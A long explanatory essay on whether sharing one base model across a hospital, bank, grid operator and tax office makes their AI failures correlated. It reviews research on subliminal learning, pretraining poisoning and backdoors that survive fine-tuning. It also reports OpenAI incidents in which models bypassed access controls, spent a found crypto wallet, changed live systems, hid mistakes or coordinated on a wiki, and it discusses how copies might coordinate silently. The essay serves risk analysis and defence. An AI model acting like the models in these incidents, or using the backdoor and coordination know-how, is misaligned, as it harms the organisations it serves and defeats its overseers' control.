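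A model can also learn things from a teacher's outputs that no reader would find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, who repeated the experiment, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model (the teacher) that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
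3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model (the student) on the remaining lists, without any mention of cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names the cat much more often than before.

The effect seems to depend on whether the two models start with the same weights. The instruction about cats slightly shifts the teacher's internal state, which leaves faint traces in the numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those traces most easily by shifting in much the same way, and so it also acquires the fondness for cats. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers may have no connection to cats. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises a mathematical theory by Cloud and colleagues, which shows that, under suitable conditions, each training step on the teacher's outputs moves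 a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

Most later experiments also show a much stronger effect when the models share a base. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that preferred cats wrote a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another model family.

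However, traits can still pass between models with different bases. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes that preferences have also passed between model families when the training data was ordinary prose.

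A weakness could in principle pass between sectors even through a channel that carries only numbers in fixed fields, which is one of the safest kinds. Suppose a hospital's assistant fills in thousands of billing forms and a bank later fine-tunes its own model on them. An inspector would see only amounts and codes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which even backdoors passed between models in this way. The bank probably has little reason to train on another model's outputs, and it can avoid the problem by not doing so.

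The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared at some LoRA ranks but not others, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It usually faded if the student's system prompt during the test differed from the one used in training. For example, one student's rate of preferring wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. But the effect isn't confined to small open models, since Cloud and colleagues also saw it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

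### Flaws that an attacker plants in the training data

An attacker can also create a weakness on purpose. Providers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could put up pages that link a trigger to some unwanted behaviour and wait for a provider to collect them. Every deployment built on the resulting model would start out with the same backdoor.

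*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

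The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the number needed stays this constant, a larger training set gives an attacker more places to hide poisoned documents without requiring more of them. But the backdoor produced gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

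### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Before a poisoned base model processes a patient's letter, the provider post-trains it to be an assistant, and the hospital may then fine-tune it. Souly and colleagues found that a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, weakened slowly as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training.

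In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of three small models, then used only clean data to train each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing an AI company's name, which might turn up in ordinary work at that company.

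Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The rates for a single try would be lower. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

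Success also depended heavily on the design of the attack. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations planted a much weaker backdoor than those that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the imitated conversations, the largest model's final rate was 3.2% even with the file-path trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attacks at later stages of training. It also refers to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to stop them.

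*MetaBackdoor* (2026) comes closest to testing what a customer might do. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its standing instructions when the input reached a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only its sorting would not have noticed the backdoor.

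A hospital therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model, although fine-tuning may well weaken it. A harmful goal that arose in training without any attacker might also survive fine-tuning. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and designed the triggers, and none found a backdoor in a commercial product. Hu and colleagues' backdoor could produce only one fixed command, and they don't know whether poisoned text can plant more flexible behavior, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code the agent is working on.

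### Poison that clean data makes stronger

A hospital might test a vendor's data by fine-tuning a trial model on it and looking for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail. The researchers told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

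Their explanation is that clean data helps the student separate the name Michael from the number task. In the poisoned lists, the two always appear together, so nothing in those lists shows which one goes with the hidden German signal, and the student mostly learns to associate the signal with the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the effect doesn't appear there. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or the signal. With these added, the student learns to associate the signal with the name instead, which can appear in any question.

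The numbers experiment relies on subliminal learning, but the same thing happened without it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. With these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the cheating examples were only a fifth of the data and the rest were clean answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the passing-grade instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction, which a tester would most likely use, didn't change.

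If a vendor's poisoned discharge letters all mention one rare drug, the hospital's own clean letters could supply the missing contrast, examples that don't mention it. The hospital would do better to test a model it has trained on the final mixture, though even then it might not think to ask about that drug. The conditions for this effect are fairly narrow. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data closely and lack the trigger, and unrelated data didn't produce the effect by itself. The experiments also mixed clean and poisoned data in a single training run, so they don't cover a hospital that fine-tunes on clean letters months after the provider trained on poisoned ones.

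### Repairing one base for everyone

The provider can repair a shared base once for everyone, which is its one real advantage over four separate bases. Under a common API, all four organisations would get the repaired model as soon as the provider installed it. This can be quick, as when OpenAI took only about a day to restore the older GPT-4o. Four different base models would each have to be searched for flaws, and a small provider might have far fewer people to do it.

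The repair takes longer to reach disconnected copies. A customer who fine-tuned the old base also has to repeat the work on the new one, or at least retest it, because a LoRA adapter is trained to work with a particular set of base weights. The hospital might put this off for months if its assistant seems to be working well.

The provider also has to know about the flaw. Jailbreaks tend to be discovered because people use them, but a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never issued the command on harmless requests. Even after the provider finds the flaw, more post-training may only bypass it without removing it, as in the circuit studies, and a customer's later fine-tuning could conceivably reactivate it.

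Until a reliable repair exists, customers can limit what a flawed model can do. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean training data, and they suggest narrow permissions, lists of approved commands and human confirmation of risky steps. These are largely the same barriers that limit an intruder, and a list of approved addresses would also stop the agent from downloading the attacker's program.

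## Whether a misaligned model would fail in every sector at once

If the provider's training produced an unintended aim, all four assistants in the running example would have it, however well their owners had isolated them. The other three organisations would have some warning after the first incident if the assistants acted on the aim at random times, but not if all four acted on the same day.

### Correlated automation failure

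Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the best-known account of how a misaligned model might come to fail in every sector at once. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the idea that training amounts to searching through a vast number of possible systems and keeping the ones that score well. Some of these systems might score well because they seek influence and a good score helps them get it. Developers could not distinguish them from systems with the intended aim by their scores.

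Influence-seeking systems would at first be useful and look harmless, because that is how they gain influence. Occasionally one would fail openly, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears, and people would deal with it. Christiano calls many systems failing together a correlated automation failure. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from what they could control after a collapse than from behaving well.

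Christiano expects the collapse to begin when society is already vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response and make the disturbance larger. More systems then face situations unlike anything in their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own.

Neither part of Christiano's account depends on shared weights. He describes an economy full of different systems that fail together because they face the same incentives and the same disaster. Failures can also cascade without a network connection, since firewalls don't protect systems from a blackout.

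The essay presents an argument but no data, and Christiano is unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many more aims would lead a system to seek influence than would match what its developers intended. But developers modify their systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to seek influence well.

### From shared weights to a shared failure

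Sharing a base model seems to make Christiano's scenario more likely. The argument has four steps:

1. The four assistants run on the same weights.
2. They therefore have the same dispositions, including any unintended one.
3. In the same circumstances, they respond in much the same way.
4. The circumstances arrive everywhere at once, all four assistants act, and people lose control in four sectors simultaneously.

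The second step is roughly right, although instructions and fine-tuning, like the weights, can change a disposition. When an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, the flattery appeared in many kinds of conversations within days.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because the circumstances usually differ. The hospital's assistant reads referral letters and the grid operator's reads maintenance logs, and the two have different tools and standing instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways that groups of agents fail, and defines it as agents on similar models having correlated vulnerabilities to the same inputs or scenarios. The guide covers agents inside one organisation, where several may well handle the same document, whereas agents in four different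 sectors share far fewer inputs.

The fourth step also depends on what the assistants can do. If the hospital's assistant can only draft letters and suggest appointments, a hidden aim might lead it to write harmful letters, but it can't take control of the hospital. Such limits help less if every organisation relies on the same safeguard and the model's behaviour defeats it. Dung and Mai make this point about alignment techniques, where several layers of protection add little safety if they fail under the same conditions.

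So a shared disposition need not lead to simultaneous action. Most of the difference lies in what sets off the harmful act.

### Rare acts and shared conditions

Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful on any task, and four sectors each run a million tasks a day. The chance that a given sector gets through the day without a harmful act is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so each sector has about a 63% chance of at least one. The chance of at least one harmful act somewhere in the four sectors is 98%, and the first comes after six hours on average.

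All four sectors will have an incident on the same day about 16% of the time (0.63⁴), even though the incidents are unrelated. Four incidents in one day would look alarming in the news, but they would be a handful of failures among four million tasks.

An act can serve as a warning only if somebody notices it. If staff catch one act in ten, a single sector will wait an average of ten days for its first warning, while four sectors that tell one another about incidents will wait two and a half days. Organisations can separate their networks and still share incident reports, and they would lose most of this benefit if they didn't share them.

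A model might instead never do the harmful thing on an ordinary day but do it on nearly every task once some condition holds. After a year in which no harmful act was seen, the four sectors would have run about 1.46 billion tasks. If they would have noticed any harmful act, they could be fairly confident that the rate on ordinary days was below about two in a billion (the 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials), but they would have learned nothing about the rate once the condition holds.

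| What sets off the act | Acts on an ordinary day, all four sectors | Acts on a day when the condition holds | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, on any task | About 4 | Not applicable | Within days, if someone notices |
| A condition that only one sector meets | None | Up to 1 million, all in that sector | One sector's failure warns the other three |
| A condition that every copy can see | None | Up to 4 million | None, unless testers happen to recreate the condition |

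A condition visible to every copy might be a date, news of a war, or a new standing instruction from the provider. Segmentation can hide some of these. News of a war reaches a disconnected copy at the grid operator only if staff type it in or it appears in the logs. But many assistants need the date, and a hospital may want its assistant to search the web.

Christiano's condition, that society could no longer recover from a collapse, is harder for a model to detect than a date. The hospital's assistant, for example, would have little evidence besides referral letters. Copies with such different information would probably conclude that the condition had been met at different times. The first copy's action might then warn the owners of the others, or it might be the shock that sets off the rest.

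### How far misbehaviour carries between sectors

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A provider's mistake in one narrow part of training could likewise affect the advice a hospital gets.

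*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the effect across sectors. The researchers wrote training data for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time, then tested each model on all 12. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so that a merely broken model would not be counted as misaligned.

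The harmful behaviour carried over more evenly to other subjects than to other tasks. Sectors differ mainly in their subjects and often share the same tasks. The bank's assistant and the hospital's both summarise documents and give advice. If a flaw in training made the model's advice harmful, it might well affect advice at both places, while the summaries at both stayed closer to normal.

Askin and colleagues also found more misalignment when the prompt allowed an answer that was both plausible and harmful. An open question about a risky investment allows such an answer, but a request to summarise a page of mathematics mostly doesn't. This is another argument for narrow tasks with fixed outputs.

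Other work suggests that misaligned behaviour can depend on small cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it sometimes did when the same questions included a reference to the sea. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" in a misaligned way 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip.

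That cue would matter mostly to a fishing company, but another of their cues could turn up in any sector. The researchers mixed ordinary helpful conversations with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. The model looked almost perfectly aligned under standard tests. When a standing instruction told it to format its answer as a Python string (a piece of text in program code), 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Software often asks a model for output in a code format, so the programs around all four assistants might contain a similar instruction. But the cue would be there from the first day, so the organisations would have a good chance of noticing the behaviour in ordinary use.

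These results may be less stable than they appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few examples of good behaviour at first appeared to reverse it almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back again repeatedly.

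Sources also differ on how well a repair works. Askin and colleagues reduced misalignment to nearly zero by fine-tuning on good answers, and the subject or task of those answers usually did not matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. Askin and colleagues did not search for hidden cues in the same way, so both results could be correct. A provider that repairs a shared model should therefore test it with prompts that resemble the faulty data.

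Misalignment can also start inside a single deployment. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a model can become broadly misaligned from text in its current input, with no change to its weights. Presenting harmful answers as examples to follow raised the rate of broad misalignment by 30.0 percentage points with financial content and 31.6 with sports content. Segmentation works well against this kind of misalignment because, if the bank's assistant picked up such examples from its document store, the other three assistants would be unaffected as long as they had separate stores.

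### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Fine-tuning experiments create misalignment on purpose, so misbehaviour that developers did not plan is better evidence of what a shared disposition looks like. OpenAI has published the largest collection of such incidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then set up a public page of incidents. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. These concerned models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

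By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes the latest additions, all from June:

- An internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.
- A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete a test.
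- A model that was looking up public data for a dashboard went on to change live systems.

In the first two cases, the model questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical, then went ahead anyway. In the wallet case, it treated the money as "effectively abandoned". The subjects of the cases have little in common, but in each one the model kept working on its task after it had reason to stop. This fits the second step of the argument, that a model's disposition carries over into different sectors.

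A fault in training could explain the similarity. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued in September that the automated graders in OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because a grader that doesn't detect the cheating gives full marks. In the hospital-bed case, the grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging the break-in.

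The cases offer much less support for the fourth step. They date from January to 6 October, and the three above had different targets and different tasks. Most of the 19 occurred in May or June, which might mean that a particular group of models was at fault, or only that OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly. Together, the cases look more like rare acts than a response to a shared condition. But OpenAI chooses what to publish and doesn't give the total number of tasks, so nobody can calculate a rate from the page. Some of the models were also internal, so no hospital or bank could have bought them.

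The warnings came worryingly late. OpenAI learned of three of the four October additions only in August or September, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for almost twelve weeks. In the example with four harmful acts a day, more than 300 would occur in twelve weeks.

Earlier warnings have led to action at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its own staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, then restored limited access. If the four organisations had been using that model, they would have benefited from a failure that happened somewhere else first.

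### Whether a model could wait for the right moment

A misaligned model could fail in every sector at once without warning only if all its copies behaved well until the condition held. To have an even chance of getting through a year of 1.46 billion tasks without a false start, the model could misjudge the moment on no more than about one task in two billion. Today's models make mistakes far more often than that. A system waiting for a larger opportunity would also probably not have made the unauthorised payment in June, which gained the model nothing beyond a finished test.

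An error rate of one in two billion is probably too strict a requirement, though, because a task such as summarising a referral letter gives a model little reason to consider whether the time has come to act. If only one task in a million raised that question, it would come up about 1,460 times a year, and an error rate of one in 2,100 would give the same even chance. More capable models may well achieve that rate.

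Repairs could also remove the warning signs without fixing the underlying problem. Christiano worries that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not pay for a more thorough solution. Dubiński and colleagues found a small version of this in the laboratory. Training on good behaviour removed the misbehaviour that ordinary tests could detect, but not the misbehaviour that appeared only with a cue.

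There is some evidence that models can reason about how their present behaviour affects later versions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes records of standard tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research in which GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, if developers trained on its output. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests did not mention training.

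A model that reasons this way could in principle behave well during training to protect a bad aim and pursue it afterwards. In the examples from Apollo, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers held. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from reasoning about how to score well in training. They report that it happens sometimes, which is very different from a model reliably waiting for years.

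The end of training would also be a poor trigger for a simultaneous failure, because each assistant would meet that condition on the day its owner switched it on. Unless the failure also depended on another condition, it would appear first at the first organisation to deploy the model.

### Copies that cannot exchange messages

A misaligned copy might have nothing to gain by acting alone. Copies that can communicate can arrange to act together, and OpenAI's agents have done so when they found a place to talk. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently, and about 1,200 found one another on a message board. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that agents made more than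 15,000 edits to the wiki over about two months. Separating networks and removing shared places to write would make coordination much harder.

Whether isolated copies could coordinate without exchanging messages is partly a question in decision theory. Philosophers have long discussed a prisoner's dilemma in which a person plays against an exact copy of themselves. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, since one player's choice has no effect on the copy's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation, because choosing to cooperate is strong evidence that the copy will too.

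Suppose a misaligned assistant at a bank is one of four copies of the same model. Normal behaviour is worth 1 to it, a joint action by all four copies is worth 10, and acting without all the others is worth 0 because people would shut it down. It should act if the chance that the other three also act is above 10%. Four copies with identical input and no randomness would make the same choice, because they would run the same calculation. A copy that treated its own choice as evidence of the others' choices would then act without exchanging any messages with them.

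Different inputs make it much less likely that all the copies act together. If each of the other three copies has an independent 50% chance of reaching the same conclusion, all three do so 12.5% of the time, which is barely enough to make the plan worth attempting. At 40% the figure drops to 6.4%, and the bank's assistant does better to behave. With ten sectors, even a 75% chance for each of the other nine copies gives only a 7.5% chance that all nine act. The risk is higher if the plan needs fewer copies. With three other copies at 50% each, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one acts, so a plan that needed only two copies in total would be worth attempting.

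The copies would also have to pick the same moment. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't arrange a place might both go to the main railway station at noon. Copies of one model should find this easier, because the same things presumably stand out to all of them. For example, many chatbots tend to answer 7 when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. If a model does so 80% of the time, four separate copies will all say 7 in about 41% of attempts. If every number were equally likely, all four would match once in a thousand attempts.

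Asking the same question in four separate sessions can easily produce that kind of matching. It shows a shared habit, but is weak evidence about whether a hospital's assistant could deliberately make the same choice as a bank's. A more relevant experiment would give each copy the instructions and documents of a different sector, tell it to choose what the others will choose, and count the matches as the instructions grow less alike.

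The wiki episode is weak evidence from outside the laboratory that assistants in four isolated sectors could coordinate silently, because the wiki agents all had web access and similar tasks, which those assistants would not. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post by the software company noze, explains the agents' choice of meeting place as a focal point. The choice is surprising, since the wiki was 25 years old and had had about twenty edits in the past decade. But the post also gives a simpler explanation, which is that the wiki's old software accepted edits by a method that few websites still allow, so agents looking for somewhere to write had few options. One of the researchers who found the activity told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues", which sounds more like trial and error than a silent agreement.

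The copies might not even aim for the same outcome. Two copies with the same weights might each aim for a high score on their own task, in which case the bank's copy would gain nothing when the grid operator's succeeds. Copies that each sought influence for themselves might be rivals. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that AI systems could avoid such conflicts by merging their aims or becoming clones of each other, but merging would presumably require communication.

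However, copies of a model can fail simultaneously without reasoning about one another. If the condition that triggers the failure is as simple as a date, four assistants can act on the same morning because each responds to it separately, just as alarm clocks set for the same time ring together. This is a more plausible cause of failure in every sector than silent cooperation, and separating the networks doesn't prevent it unless that also hides the condition from the assistants.

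## Whether different models in different sectors fail independently

Copies of one model can all act at the same time because they share weights, so an obvious precaution is to give each sector a different base model. If the hospital ran on a Claude model, the bank on GPT, the grid operator on Gemini and the tax office on Nemotron, a mistake in Anthropic's training would affect only the hospital. But the four developers train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods, and they may well make some of the same mistakes.

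Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in any given year. If four sectors share one model, all four have the flaw in 10% of years. If each sector uses a different model and the models fail independently, all four have a flaw in 0.01% of years (0.1⁴), but at least one does in 34% of years (1 − 0.9⁴). The average number of affected sectors is 0.4 a year either way. Using different models makes it more likely that at least one sector is affected and much less likely that all four are, provided the models fail independently.

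### The dispute about software monocultures

Security experts had much the same argument about Windows. In September 2003 Dan Geer and several colleagues published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance. They argued, as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Report Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003), that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. Several of them did not think Microsoft's software was especially bad. One, Perry Metzger, expected the same problem if every machine ran Mac OS X.

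Buying identical spare machines does not help, because they fail in the same way. Geer made this point in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* and wanted Microsoft to publish its main interface specifications, which would make it easier for other companies to build alternatives. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) also compares software to farming, where a single-crop field needs more and more fertiliser and energy to survive.

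In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method and there is no virus or other shock. When firms judge separately, one firm may recognize a good applicant whom another underrates, but a shared algorithm underrates the same applicant everywhere. For example, if two firms share an algorithm that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, both firms reject the same 10%. If each firm uses its own method, with a 15% error rate and independent mistakes, both reject only 2.25%. Each firm may still prefer the more accurate algorithm, so they can all end up using it even though they would be better off as a group with separate methods.

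Other experts defended monocultures. Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report, but *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) lists several flaws in the argument against monocultures. Running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and a single system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. Two systems also provide very little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in a natural population. And a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a second system gives attackers another way in.

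The last objection is weaker if the hospital and the bank have separate networks as well as different models, because an attacker who compromises the hospital's model then gains access mostly to the hospital's systems. Different models and separate networks therefore work better together than either does alone.

The point about expertise applies to AI, because a large provider can afford more safety testing than four small ones and can repair a shared model once for everyone. If four smaller providers each had a 15% yearly chance of a serious flaw, an average of 0.6 sectors would be affected each year, up from 0.4. All four would still fail together in only 0.05% of years if the flaws were independent. Whether separate models are worth the extra failures depends on how much worse it is to lose four sectors at once than one at a time. It could be much worse if recovery depends on help from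 the sectors that still work.

A monoculture can also include some variety. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, consider the usual view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading. After analysing how attackers would react, they recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity, where software makes each copy slightly different. Operating systems do this when they load a program's parts at random places in memory, so an attack that relies on a particular address works on one machine but fails on the next. Tan and colleagues' secret rearrangement of a base model applies the same idea to AI, and it made prepared jailbreaks work much less often.

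Automated diversity mostly protects against attackers who need to know a system's internal details. A logic error in a program remains wherever the program is loaded in memory. Similarly, an unintended aim that a model learned in training would probably survive any rearrangement of the model's internals that leaves its answers unchanged.

### Programs by authors who never spoke

In N-version programming, engineers try to make versions of a program fail independently by having several teams write them separately from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Airbus used a form of this with two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method assumes that teams who work apart make different mistakes.

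*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

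Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so students having the same teachers can't explain all the shared failures.

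In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more than one student made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and these students forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, careful testing by each AI developer could leave behind mainly the flaws that the developers share.

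Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and its designers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The result has held up in a repetition with AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents running on 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected.

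Much of the overlap came from another geometry mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, and many used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and they made it in different programming languages.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures (10,469 of about 18,600). Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 tests and a group of three failed 419.

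*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures. Using different models made failures more independent, while changing the programming language or the prompt had much less effect.

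### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

In an early study of shared failures in AI, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. Sharing training data made shared failures more common, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for text, speech and images and found some users whom every available system misclassified. Improvements to one system rarely helped those users. Both studies examined systems much less capable than today's, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

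In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models, using data mostly from multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
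| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. This baseline is low, since exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and students who don't know an answer presumably also tend to pick the same ones. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail together. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong independently, they are both wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%.

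Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM the difference was only about 2 percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, as larger and more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this trend continues, buying from several companies will provide less variety as their models improve.

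One pair of models on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A hospital and a bank that deliberately chose models from different companies might still end up with nearly the same model, and would have no easy way to find out.

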